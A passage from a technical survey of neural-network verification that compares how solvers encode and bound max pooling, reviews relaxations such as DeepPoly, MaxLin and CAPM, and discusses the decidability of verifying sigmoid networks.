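In the formula for two numbers, $b$ has to reach the output without passing through a ReLU. This is no problem for Reluplex or Marabou, which accept any linear equation. But some tools and file formats only allow ordinary layers, in which every value goes through the activation function. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, needed a form that fits such layers, and used

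$$\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - l) + l,$$

where $l$ is a known lower bound on $b$. The second ReLU is always active, so it never needs a split.

DNNV, which translates networks between verifiers' formats, has a version that doesn't need the bound. According to its *DNN Simplification* page, DNNV replaces each comparison with $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$. The last two terms add up to $b$. Their phases are known in advance if $b$ can't be negative, but if $b$ can have either sign, each comparison gives the solver two more undecided ReLUs, even though they only pass $b$ to the next layer.

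The conversion also makes the network deeper. Šíma and Cabessa, in *The Power of Max Pooling Layer*, prove that no ReLU network with two layers, counting the output layer, can compute the maximum of more than two non-negative numbers. Their construction computes the maximum of $n$ such numbers with $n$ ReLUs and $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ layers, if connections may skip layers. This is one more ReLU than the count above because the output unit is also a ReLU.

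### Counting the cases

The two encodings describe the same function but divide it into different numbers of cases:

| Window | ReLUs after conversion | Combinations of ReLU phases | Phases of a max constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3×3 | 8 | 256 | 9 |
| 4×4 | 15 | 32,768 | 16 |

The extra combinations come from comparisons between inputs that are not the maximum. Suppose $x_4$ is the largest value in a 2×2 window. The second and third comparisons establish this, whether or not $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. So $x_4$ is the maximum in two of the eight combinations, as is each of the other inputs. With a chain, the repetition is uneven. The last value in a 3×3 window is the maximum in 128 of the 256 combinations, and the first value in only one.

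A solver can waste a lot of work on this if it splits first on whether $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. Both halves of the search still contain the case in which $x_4$ is the largest input, so the solver may have to refute that case twice. The split is never necessary once $m_2$ has been selected as the maximum in the final comparison, because the linear constraints already make $m_1$ at least as large as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the solver can set it to exactly the larger of the two.

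The worst-case count overstates the difference for a solver that splits in a good order. If the solver splits on the final comparison first and then only on the winning pair, it needs four cases, the same as the native constraint. But a ReLU solver doesn't normally treat some ReLUs as parts of one maximum. Reluplex, for example, splits on a ReLU that it has repaired too often, wherever that ReLU came from. Conflict analysis can avoid some of the extra cases, because a contradiction that doesn't involve the comparison of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rules out the same case on both sides of that split.

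### Max as its own constraint

In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues show how Marabou's preprocessor rewrites a max constraint for two inputs, and the same pattern works for $k$. The preprocessor introduces a *slack variable* for each input, which measures how far that input falls short of the output:

$$y - x_i = a_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0 \qquad (i = 1, \dots, k).$$

These constraints make $y$ at least as large as every input. To make $y$ equal one of them, the solver splits into $k$ cases. Case $i$ adds the bound $a_i \le 0$, which together with $a_i \ge 0$ forces $y = x_i$. As with the ReLU, a split changes only a bound, not the simplex equations. If two inputs tie for the maximum, the same values satisfy both cases, and the encoding is still correct.

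Bounds on the inputs can remove many of these cases before any split. Take a window with

$$x_1 \in [0, 1], \quad x_2 \in [0, 1.5], \quad x_3 \in [2, 4], \quad x_4 \in [1, 3].$$

The output is at least 2 because $x_3$ is, so $a_1$ is at least $2 - 1 = 1$ and $a_2$ is at least $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. Since neither can be zero, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ can be the maximum, and two phases remain. If a split elsewhere in the network later brings the upper limit of $x_4$ below 2, only $x_3$ is left and the constraint becomes the linear equation $y = x_3$. Marabou's preprocessor removes constraints that become linear in this way before the search begins.

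The converted version of the same window does worse. Simple interval arithmetic gives $m_1 \in [0, 2.5]$ and $m_2 \in [1, 6]$, because it treats the two occurrences of $x_2$ in the formula for $m_1$ as independent, and does the same with $x_4$ in the formula for $m_2$. These ranges overlap, so all three ReLUs stay undecided. Adding the triangle relaxation of each ReLU settles the final comparison, but not the comparison of $x_1$ with $x_2$, which could go either way even though neither of them can affect the output.

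Max also fits the two search methods described earlier, though a Reluplex-style repair has more options than for a ReLU. If $y$ is too low, the solver can raise it or lower every input that exceeds it. If $y$ is too high, the solver can lower it or raise any one of the $k$ inputs to match. For DeepSoI, which minimises the total violation, a natural measure of each violation is the smallest slack variable, $\min(a_1, \dots, a_k)$, which is zero exactly when the output equals one of the inputs. The method would then tentatively choose which input is the maximum in each window and try a different one when it got stuck.

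### One binary variable per input

Solvers for *mixed-integer programming* accept linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They can express the choice of a winner with a variable $\delta_i$ for each input, equal to 1 if $x_i$ is the winner and 0 if it isn't. Bunel and colleagues give the encoding as

$$y \ge x_i, \qquad y \le x_i + (u_{\max} - l_i)(1 - \delta_i), \qquad \sum_i \delta_i = 1, \qquad \delta_i \in \{0, 1\},$$

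where $l_i$ is a lower bound on $x_i$ and $u_{\max}$ is the largest upper bound of any input. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) presents the same constraints and traces them to several papers published from 2017 onwards.

In the window above, $u_{\max}$ is 4. Setting $\delta_3 = 1$ turns the second constraint for $x_3$ into $y \le x_3$, which together with $y \ge x_3$ gives $y = x_3$. For $x_1$, the constraint becomes $y \le x_1 + 4$, which always holds because $y$ never exceeds 4 and $x_1$ is never negative. The large constant makes the constraint redundant for inputs not selected as the maximum.

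The constant is often larger than it needs to be. Inputs to the same window usually come from overlapping patches of the image, so they tend to rise and fall together. For example, if one input is $p + q$ and another is $p$, with $p$ between 0 and 10 and $q$ between −1 and 1, the formula gives the second input a constant of $11 - 0 = 11$, although the first can exceed the second by at most 1. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) calculate a separate constant for each pair of inputs from the greatest possible difference between them, which here is 1.

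Anderson and colleagues also describe a more thorough test for which inputs the encoding can drop. For each input, a linear program finds the largest margin by which it could exceed all the others, and the input can be dropped if that margin isn't positive. If $q$ above were restricted to $[0, 1]$, this test would eliminate the second input, while comparing ranges would not, because $[0, 10]$ and $[0, 11]$ overlap. The test requires solving one linear program per input. They ran experiments only on ReLU networks, so they don't report how much either idea helps with pooling.

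Large constants can also cause wrong answers, because these solvers tolerate small numerical errors and a large constant magnifies them. Bunel and colleagues found that several versions of their mixed-integer encoding returned spurious counterexamples on a benchmark with max pooling. These versions stopped at the first solution where the output was zero. The version that solved every query minimised the output instead and stopped only when it became negative.

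### Pooling before the activation function

Convolutional networks often apply a ReLU to every output of a convolution and then pool the results. For a verifier it is usually better to swap the two steps:

$$\max_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\max_i a_i\bigr).$$

The two sides are equal because the ReLU never decreases, so the largest input always gives the largest output, or ties for it. The values −2, 3, 1 and −1 give 3 whether the ReLU or the maximum is applied first. If all four values are negative, both sides are zero.

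Applying max pooling before ReLU leaves one ReLU per window instead of one per input. For a 24×24 grid with non-overlapping 2×2 windows, this reduces the number of ReLUs from 576 to 144. In a single window, the number of phase combinations falls from $2^4 \times 4 = 64$ to $4 \times 2 = 8$ with a native max constraint, and from $2^7 = 128$ to $2^4 = 16$ with max converted to ReLUs. The function itself has only five linear pieces, since the output is the largest of the four inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. A max constraint with zero as a fifth input would have exactly five phases.

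The same swap works for any activation function that never decreases, including leaky ReLU and the sigmoid, but not for the absolute value. The swap works only if no other part of the network uses the ReLU outputs, and it saves less when the pooling windows overlap.

Moving max pooling before the ReLUs can also increase the number of undecided ReLUs with DNNV's form of the conversion. When the ReLUs come first, every input to the pooling layer is non-negative, so two of the three ReLUs in each comparison have a known phase, and a 2×2 window has at most seven undecided ReLUs. When pooling comes first, the inputs may be negative, and the window can have up to ten. The other two forms of the conversion don't have this problem.

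### Planet's treatment of max pooling

Planet, the verifier behind the triangle relaxation of the ReLU, handled max pooling natively in 2017. Its developer, Ehlers, wanted to avoid simulating each pooling unit with "a much larger number of ReLU nodes" (*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, 2017).

Planet lets a SAT engine choose the phases from the start, an approach Katz and colleagues had found too slow with general SMT solvers. It uses two true/false variables for each ReLU and one for each input of a pooling unit. Clauses ensure that exactly one variable per unit is true. For a window of 16 inputs, one clause requires at least one input to be selected as the maximum, and 120 clauses each rule out selecting a particular pair.

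What makes this workable is a linear relaxation of the whole network, which Planet builds before the search. It first calculates rough bounds by interval arithmetic. It then minimises and maximises the value of each unit by linear programming, with the property under test among the constraints, and uses the new bounds to build a tighter relaxation. It repeats this until the bounds barely change. The search itself goes as follows:

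1. The SAT engine works out what follows from the phases chosen so far and from the clauses.
2. Planet passes bounds through the network to find further phases that must hold, and returns to the first step if it finds any.
3. A linear programming solver checks whether the chosen phases are compatible with the relaxation.
4. If they aren't, Planet adds a clause that excludes the conflicting combination. If they are and every unit has a phase, the answer is SAT. Otherwise the SAT engine picks another phase and the loop continues.

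When every combination has been excluded, the answer is UNSAT.

Ehlers illustrates the second step with a pooling unit fed by two ReLUs, $r_1$ with an output between 0 and 1.5 and $r_2$ with an output between 0.1 and 2. If the SAT engine makes $r_1$ inactive, its output is 0, which is always less than the output of $r_2$, so the pooling unit must select $r_2$. The pooling unit's output can also constrain its inputs. If it has to output between 0.5 and 0.7 and $r_1$ is inactive, then $r_2$ must be active, because no other input could supply a positive value. These checks take time proportional to the size of the network, far less than a call to the linear programming solver takes.

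The fourth step searches for a small conflict. Planet loosens the constraint for each chosen phase with a slack variable and minimizes the total slack. It then makes the constraint with the most slack strict again and repeats until the linear program has no solution. These strict constraints are enough to cause the contradiction, so the new clause involves only their phases.

Ehlers's first experiment used a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has six inputs, 40 linear units, a layer of pooling units with four inputs each, 19 ReLUs and two outputs. For 100 examples, Planet searched for the largest change in the inputs that left the prediction the same, which produced 500 queries. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical. But when Ehlers gave them the constraints of Planet's relaxation, both improved greatly, and Gurobi became slightly faster than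 Planet on most queries. Planet's advantage therefore came mainly from the relaxation, and its native treatment of max in the search seems to have mattered less, at least on a network of this size.

The second network classified 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 95% accuracy on the test images. It had a convolutional layer with three channels of 13×13 units, a pooling layer with 48 units of 16 inputs each, and two fully connected layers with 18 ReLUs in total. The pooling layer has $16^{48} = 2^{192}$ possible phase combinations, compared with $2^{18}$ for the ReLUs. (Ehlers gives the total for the network as $2^{162}$, but his formula gives $2^{210}$.) Converting the pooling units to ReLUs would have added 720 ReLUs.

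Planet ran on a single core of a laptop processor, with these results:

| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An image that scores as a 2 by a margin of at least 20 | SAT | 4 min 25 s |
| The same with a margin of 30 | SAT | 32 min 35 s |
| The same with a margin of 35 | none | over 4 hours |
| The same with a margin of 50 | UNSAT | 4 min 41 s |
| A certain 3 classified as a 4, each pixel changed by up to 8% | UNSAT | 1 min 47 s |
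| The same with changes of up to 12% | none | over 4 hours |
| The same 3 as a 4, with any change that differs by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels | UNSAT | 9 min 2 s |

The last three queries left pixels near the edge of the image unchanged. They concern one image and one wrong label, so even the UNSAT answers don't prove local robustness. The margin queries were hardest near the boundary between SAT and UNSAT. Planet settled margins of 30 and 50 but not 35. Gurobi, using Planet's relaxation, couldn't settle the margin of 35 in four hours either.

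### Build max in, or convert it?

Unlike Ehlers, Bunel and colleagues aimed to compare solvers on the same queries, and they could include Reluplex only by converting max to ReLUs. They also needed max for some networks without pooling layers, because their framework turns every property into a question about the sign of a single output, and a property with an "or" becomes a maximum. For example, "$y_1 \ge 0$ or $y_2 \ge 0$" is the same as $\max(y_1, y_2) \ge 0$.

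Conversion tools take this further, since one translation can serve many solvers. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, looked at 13 verifiers and 19 benchmarks. Of the 223 pairings that seemed possible, 68 worked without their tool and 166 worked with it, because it converts between formats, network structures and properties. Planet's collision benchmark was one of the few that DNNV couldn't handle, because its pooling layer works on a plain list of numbers, which ONNX, the format DNNV reads, can't express. Marabou and a generalised Reluplex could use a separate version of the benchmark in which the pooling units had already been converted to ReLU layers.

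There is little evidence on which encoding is faster. When Bunel and colleagues ran the 500 collision queries, Planet with native max and Reluplex with converted max were both extremely fast, and most of the solvers tested finished every query within about 10 seconds. The network is too small to show which encoding is faster. The comparison also changes the solver along with the encoding, and the two solvers perform very differently even without pooling. On the aircraft networks, which have none, Reluplex solved 79% of the queries within two hours, while Planet failed on every satisfiable one.

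A native constraint is better on case counts, especially for large windows, where conversion adds many comparisons between inputs that can't be the maximum. For 2×2 windows the difference is modest, and conversion allows the use of solvers that have no max constraint, such as PICID.

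## How tightly can max pooling be bounded without splitting?

Even with an exact encoding of max pooling, the solver must still choose a phase for each window. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) describes such case splitting as often the most computationally demanding part of verification. Tight bounds reduce splitting by fixing the phases of units in advance, so the quality of a linear relaxation of max affects how large a network even a complete solver can handle.

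Take a window with two inputs, $a$ between 0 and 3 and $b$ between 1 and 2, and output $y = \max(a, b)$. Here $y$ never exceeds 3. Suppose the next layer contains a ReLU with input $y - 3.2$. This ReLU is always inactive, but the solver can avoid splitting on it only if it can show $y \le 3.2$.

If the solver writes the maximum as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and uses interval arithmetic, $a - b$ lies between $0 - 2 = -2$ and $3 - 1 = 2$. The ReLU is then at most 2, $b$ is at most 2, and their sum is at most 4. This bound is too high because the calculation uses $b = 1$ inside the ReLU and $b = 2$ outside it.

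The triangle relaxation of the same ReLU, with $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) \le \frac{2\,(a - b + 2)}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y \le \frac{a+b}{2} + 1.$$

The right-hand side reaches 3.5 at $a = 3$, $b = 2$. This is closer, but the solver would still have to split.

Treating max directly is simpler and better here. Neither input exceeds 3, so $y \le 3$, which settles the matter.

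A constant bound is not always enough, though, because it doesn't capture how the output depends on the inputs. Suppose another unit computes $y - a$, which is never more than 2. From $y \le 3$ and $a \ge 0$, the solver can only conclude that $y - a \le 3$. A tighter bound is $y \le 2 + a/3$, which is valid because $2 + a/3$ is at least $b$ when $a \ge 0$ and $b \le 2$, and at least $a$ when $a \le 3$. It gives $y - a \le 2 - 2a/3 \le 2$, and it still implies $y \le 3$.

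### From Planet to the 2022 formula

For a window with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, where $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$, the inequalities $y \ge x_i$ together force the output $y$ to be at least the maximum, so no valid lower bound can improve on them. The methods differ in their upper bounds. Let $l_{\max}$ be the largest of the lower limits $l_i$.

Planet, the 2017 verifier, used

$$y \le l_{\max} + \sum_i (x_i - l_i).$$

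With every input at its lower limit, the output is $l_{\max}$. The formula then adds the amount by which each input exceeds its lower limit, although only one input can be the maximum. In the example, this gives $y \le a + b$, which can be as high as 5. Planet also computes interval bounds, so it still has the bound $y \le 3$.

DeepPoly, a 2019 method that Marabou and several other verifiers use, trades precision for speed. It bounds each unit with one linear expression from above and one from below, then substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For max pooling, its lower bound is the input with the highest lower limit, and its upper bound is a constant, the highest upper limit of any input. In the example, these bounds are $y \ge b$ and $y \le 3$. If one input's lower limit exceeds every other input's upper limit, DeepPoly sets $y$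 equal to that input. CNN-Cert, a similar method, uses a sloping upper bound. In the example, this is $(a+b)/2 + 1$, the same as in the triangle relaxation.

Ostrovsky and colleagues proposed a tighter set of upper bounds as part of CNN-Abs, their verifier for convolutional networks:

$$y \le \lambda + \sum_i \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i - \lambda)}{u_i - l_i}\,(x_i - l_i) \quad\text{for } \lambda = l_{\max} \text{ and } \lambda = u_{\min},$$

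$$y \le u_f\,\frac{u_s - l_f}{u_f - l_f} + x_f\,\frac{u_f - u_s}{u_f - l_f}.$$

The input $x_f$ has the largest upper limit, $u_f$, and its lower limit is $l_f$. The second-largest upper limit is $u_s$, and $u_{\min}$ is the smallest upper limit that is at least $l_{\max}$. The ReLU in the formula acts only on known limits, so its value is constant and it adds no phases. If $u_s < l_{\max}$, only $x_f$ can be the maximum, and the formula reduces to $y = x_f$.

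In the example, $l_{\max} = 1$, $u_{\min} = u_s = 2$, $u_f = 3$ and $l_f = 0$, so the three bounds are

$$y \le 1 + \tfrac23 a + (b - 1) = \tfrac23 a + b, \qquad y \le 2 + \tfrac13 a, \qquad y \le 3\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 a = 2 + \tfrac13 a.$$

The last two always coincide for two inputs, but they can differ for larger windows.

To see why the bounds with $\lambda$ are valid, suppose $x_M$ is the maximum. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so dropping all but the term for $x_M$ can only lower the total. This leaves a straight line in $x_M$ that rises from $\lambda$ at $x_M = l_M$ to $u_M$ at $x_M = u_M$. Since $\lambda$ is at least $l_M$, the line is never below $x_M$.

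Ostrovsky and colleagues illustrate the gain on a toy network with four inputs, two between −1 and 1 and two between −2 and 2. A convolution takes the differences between neighbouring inputs, two pooling units each take the larger of two adjacent differences, and the output is their sum. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 7, as does a linear program that combines the bounds of Planet, DeepPoly and CNN-Cert. The new bounds reduce it to 6.5, halfway from 7 to the true maximum of 6. The experiments with CNN-Abs on real networks do not isolate how much these bounds contribute to its performance.

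### Ti-Lin and MaxLin

The expression with $\lambda$ also gives the third inequality at $\lambda = u_s$ and DeepPoly's constant at $\lambda = u_f$. Any $\lambda \ge l_{\max}$ gives a valid upper bound. A linear programming solver can use several of these bounds at once, but a back-substitution method keeps only one per unit, so its tightness depends on the choice of $\lambda$.

*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) presents Ti-Lin, which chooses the upper bound with the smallest volume between it and the true function. For a linear bound over a box of inputs, this is the bound with the lowest value at the centre of the box. Ti-Lin's rule is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to the larger of $l_{\max}$ and the third-largest upper limit. In the example, this gives $\tfrac23 a + b$, which is 2.5 at the centre ($a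 = b = 1.5$) but has a maximum of 4.

MaxLin is a later method from Xiao, Ma and colleagues, in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. It minimises the greatest value of the upper bound instead, and always uses $\lambda = u_s$:

$$y \le u_s + \frac{u_f - u_s}{u_f - l_f}\,(x_f - l_f).$$

This bound is the third inequality of the 2022 formula rearranged, and in the example it gives $2 + a/3$. At the centre of the box, Ti-Lin's and MaxLin's bounds both equal $(u_f + u_s)/2$, so MaxLin's is as tight by Ti-Lin's own criterion. MaxLin's bound also depends on only one input. Smaller coefficients help because back-substitution multiplies errors in the bounds of earlier layers by them. Xiao and colleagues prove that when a pooling layer follows ReLUs with the usual triangle upper bound, MaxLin's upper bound minimises the volume for the ReLU and pooling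 layers taken together.

The best choice depends on what the next layer computes, as the example shows:

| Upper bound on $y$ | Where it comes from | Limit on $y$ | Limit on $y - a$ | Limit on $y - a - b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4$ | Intervals, max written as a ReLU | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| $\frac{a+b}{2} + 1$ | Triangle relaxation, CNN-Cert | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| $a + b$ | Planet | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| $3$ | DeepPoly | 3 | 3 | 2 |
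| $\frac23 a + b$ | Ti-Lin | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| $2 + \frac13 a$ | MaxLin | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both $\frac23 a + b$ and $2 + \frac13 a$ | Ostrovsky and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| True value | | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With two inputs, the 2022 formula is as tight as any set of linear inequalities in $a$, $b$ and $y$ can be. With four inputs, the size of an ordinary 2×2 window, it can miss a useful bound. Suppose the inputs all have a lower limit of 0 and their upper limits are 4, 3, 2 and 1. At the point (1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4), the formula allows $y$ to be as high as 3.4. Setting $\lambda = 2$, as Ti-Lin does, lowers this to 3.2, the lowest limit that any valid linear inequality can give at that point. A solver that can handle one more inequality per window could add the one with $\lambda = 2$.

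Both Ti-Lin and MaxLin were built to find the largest perturbation $\delta$ for which they can prove an image robust. They test a value of $\delta$, raise it after a success, lower it after a failure, and stop after 15 rounds. The experiments compare the average $\delta$ over about ten images per network.

Xiao, Bai and colleagues tested Ti-Lin on 13 networks with max pooling, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64×64 colour images in 200 classes. When $\delta$ limits the change to each pixel, as in our definition of local robustness, Ti-Lin proved robustness for values of $\delta$ 37% to 114% larger than CNN-Cert did and 8% to 26% larger than DeepPoly did, in about the same time. The paper's largest gains, 236% over CNN-Cert and 43% over DeepPoly, were for perturbations measured by their total size across all pixels.

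The MaxLin experiments covered networks with 8,080 to 703,512 units. For per-pixel changes, MaxLin's $\delta$ was 36% to 111% larger than CNN-Cert's, 14% to 62% larger than DeepPoly's and 4% to 49% larger than Ti-Lin's. MaxLin also had a larger $\delta$ than 3DCertify, which searches through many candidate upper bounds, on all but one network, and ran up to five times faster. On the largest network, MaxLin took about three hours per image and proved an average $\delta$ of 0.00128 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

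These figures may overstate MaxLin's gain over Ti-Lin. The MaxLin and Ti-Lin papers have ten networks in common and report identical CNN-Cert results for them, but the MaxLin paper's values for Ti-Lin are 17% to 34% lower than the originals. Against the original values, MaxLin does better on only three of the ten. A different ReLU relaxation might explain the discrepancy. MaxLin still has an algebraic advantage for a single window, but the size of its advantage on whole networks is unclear.

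### CAPM and the return to ReLUs

*CAPM* returns to relaxing the ReLUs in the converted form of max, which gives a bound of 3.5 in the example, but makes the computation faster. It turns the relaxed problem into its *dual*, an optimisation problem in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid bound for the original. The dual is structured like a neural network, so one pass through it produces a bound without a linear programming solver. CAPM also needs the range of each running maximum in the chain of comparisons. It uses the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit among the inputs compared so far, which avoids solving a separate problem for every comparison.

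The experiments used three standard network designs with max pooling added, on 100 images per dataset. PRIMA, one of the tools in the comparison, bounds several units jointly. On normally trained MNIST networks, the tools proved these shares of the correctly classified images robust:

| Network and $\delta$ | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.03 | 65% in 1.1 s | 40% in 9.5 s | 79% in 230 s |
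| Medium, 0.01 | 93% in 4.7 s | 95% in 11 s | 96% in 15 s |
| Large, 0.01 | 73% in 338 s | 86% in 1,493 s | 86% in 5,560 s |

Times are averages per image. CAPM was the fastest of the three on each network but proved fewer images robust than PRIMA. Its lead was much clearer on CIFAR-10, where it proved 87.5% of the images robust for the small network at $\delta = 0.0024$, compared with 26% for PRIMA and 25% for DeepPoly. DeepPoly's constant upper bound may be part of the reason, because it discards the connection between a window's output and its inputs, which the triangles keep.

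CAPM also did far better than α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on branch and bound, but that comparison is not very informative. Branch and bound needed too much memory or time on these networks, so the experimenters counted every image that required it as a failure.

### The limit for a single unit

The linear inequalities a solver adds for one unit must allow every real input-output pair, so they also allow every point on the line segment between two such pairs. The tightest region they can describe, however many there are, is the *convex hull* of the function's graph, which is the smallest convex region containing all the real pairs. Anderson and colleagues call a mixed-integer formulation *sharp* if it describes exactly this region once the solver lets the integer variables take fractional values. They give a sharp formulation for the maximum of several weighted sums over a box of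 inputs, which covers a convolution followed by max pooling.

The box in their formulation bounds the inputs to the convolution, not the inputs to the pooling window. This matters because the inputs to a window often depend on the same pixels. Suppose $a = 3s$ and $b = 1 + s$, where $s$ is a pixel value between 0 and 1. The ranges of $a$ and $b$ are the same as before, but the two now rise together. At $s = 0.5$, both equal 1.5, so the true maximum is also 1.5. The 2022 formula, which uses only the separate ranges of $a$ and $b$, allows $y$ to be as high as 2.5 there. The convex hull over $s$ has the upper bound $y \le 1 + 2s$, which limits $y$ to 2 at the same point.

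The same idea closes the remaining gap in the toy network of Ostrovsky and colleagues. Bounding each pooling unit with its exact convex hull over the network's four inputs lowers the upper bound on the output from 6.5 to 6, the true maximum.

Anderson and colleagues show that for ReLUs, the usual formulation with large constants can be looser than the convex hull by an amount that grows with the number of inputs. A sharp formulation needs more inequalities, so they provide a procedure that looks for one that the solver's current solution violates and adds it. Their formulation for max stays as tight as possible for that unit when the solver fixes some of the integer variables during branching. But they note that combining the best relaxation of each unit does not give the best relaxation of the whole network.

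### Bounding several units at once

Single-unit relaxations do not capture how the outputs of different units are related. For example, two overlapping pooling windows might compute $y = \max(a, b)$ and $z = \max(a, b, c)$, where $c$ is small. The true value of $z$ is never lower than $y$. But at $a = b = 1.5$, separate relaxations allow $y = 2.5$ and $z = 1.5$, so a later unit that computes $y - z$ could appear to reach 1 when its true maximum is 0. Adding the joint inequality $z \ge y$ removes this error.

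A *multi-neuron relaxation* adds inequalities of this kind, but there are many possible combinations. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) consider combinations in which each unit has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two are non-zero. Two units have 4 such combinations, three have 20 and four have 72. They therefore select only two or three units from one layer, using a score that estimates where a tighter bound would most affect the network's output. For each combination, they calculate a bound for every choice of phases and keep the loosest, which holds whichever phases apply. They then use the new inequalities in linear programs to tighten the limits on individual units.

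The method, built into Marabou, solved 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 for Marabou with DeepPoly alone. A version that applied joint bounds to nearly all the units solved only 94 because calculating the bounds took so long.

The method covers max, but there is little evidence that it helps there. Only one test network contained max units, alongside ReLU and sign units, and it was fully connected. Marabou solved 18 of that network's 36 queries both with and without the joint bounds, and the average time for solved queries fell from 6,742 to 6,138 seconds with them. The clearest gain was on a leaky ReLU network, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. The experiments did not test joint bounds on the pooling layers of a convolutional network.

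### How a solver uses the bounds between splits

DeepPoly, CNN-Cert, Ti-Lin, MaxLin and CAPM are incomplete on their own, so when they fail to prove a property, it may or may not hold. The sharp formulation is also incomplete if a solver uses only its linear part, but it is complete if the solver branches to force the integer variables to take whole-number values. Planet and Marabou are also complete because they split cases.

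Every split changes the limits, so the solver can calculate a new relaxation after each one. Suppose a split elsewhere in the network lowers the upper limit of $a$ from 3 to 1.5. Then $b$ has the largest upper limit, and the 2022 formula gives $y \le \tfrac13 a + b$ and $y \le 1 + \tfrac12 b$, so $y$ is at most 2.

Splitting on the pooling unit itself also narrows the limits. With the original ranges, if $a$ is the maximum, it must be at least 1 because $b$ is at least 1. If $b$ is the maximum, $a$ can be at most 2. Either limit may fix units in earlier layers.

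A search may involve thousands of splits, so the time each relaxation takes matters as much as its precision. Shmuel and Katz compute their joint bounds only once, before the first split, and use DeepPoly to update the limits after that, because repeating the joint calculation would take too long.

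## What can a solver do with sigmoid, tanh and softmax?

A solver can reduce a ReLU, sign or max unit to linear constraints by fixing its phase. This doesn't work for the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, because the function is still curved on each part of the input range, however finely the solver splits it. The same is true of tanh, a rescaled sigmoid ($\tanh x = 2\sigma(2x) - 1$), and of softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities.

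A solver can still prove properties of such networks by enclosing each curve between straight lines. The sigmoid bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If $x$ lies between 0 and 4, the line joining the two ends of the curve lies below it, and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at 4, and rounded coefficients, this gives

$$0.5 + 0.120\,x \;\le\; \sigma(x) \;\le\; 0.982 + 0.018\,(x - 4).$$

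If the property holds at every point between the two lines, it also holds on the curve. But the enclosure is loose. At $x = 1$ it allows outputs from 0.62 to 0.93, while the true value is 0.731. When a proof fails, the solver has to tighten the enclosure, and the methods below differ mainly in where and when they do this.

### Is the problem decidable?

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can determine whether any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison is true. He also asked whether this still holds when the exponential function is added. That question has been open since the 1950s, although Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Albarghouthi's textbook lists the exponential among the functions that make arithmetic undecidable, but the known proof of undecidability also relies on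 the sine.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) showed in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an algorithm that always answers queries about networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. NLReLU is the less common function $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1)$.

One direction of the proof is short. The constraint $y = \sigma(x)$ means the same as $(e^x + 1)\,y = e^x$, so an algorithm for arithmetic with the exponential would also handle sigmoid networks. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues had to build multiplication and a form of the exponential out of activation functions. Their key step is a formula for the logarithm. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

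$$\sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \mathrm{NLReLU}(x) = \ln x.$$

A query can express the inverse functions by constraining variables $a$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(a) = x$ and $\tanh(b) = x$. For $x \ge 1$, $\mathrm{NLReLU}(x - 1)$ equals $\ln x$. With logarithms, a query can also express multiplication, because $\ln(uv) = \ln u + \ln v$.

Isac and colleagues could not prove this direction without NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, verification might therefore be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. An earlier result shows that it is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

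A tiny network that computes $\tanh(x) - 2\sigma(2x) + 1$ outputs zero for every $x$, but a verifier that encloses the two units separately with lines cannot prove that the output never exceeds 0. There is always some space between the lines and the curves, so the enclosures contain a point with a positive output no matter how often the verifier splits the range. With a finite number of splits, it can prove that the output never exceeds 0.001.

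Allowing a small error also changes the complexity of verification. For networks of ReLU and sigmoid units, deciding whether an output can reach a threshold is NP-complete if the answer may be off by a fixed tolerance. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. Isac and colleagues showed how to convert any query with linear constraints on the outputs into this threshold form by adding a few units to the end of the network. The tolerance then applies to the output of the enlarged network, not to each unit.

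### Replacing the curve with straight pieces

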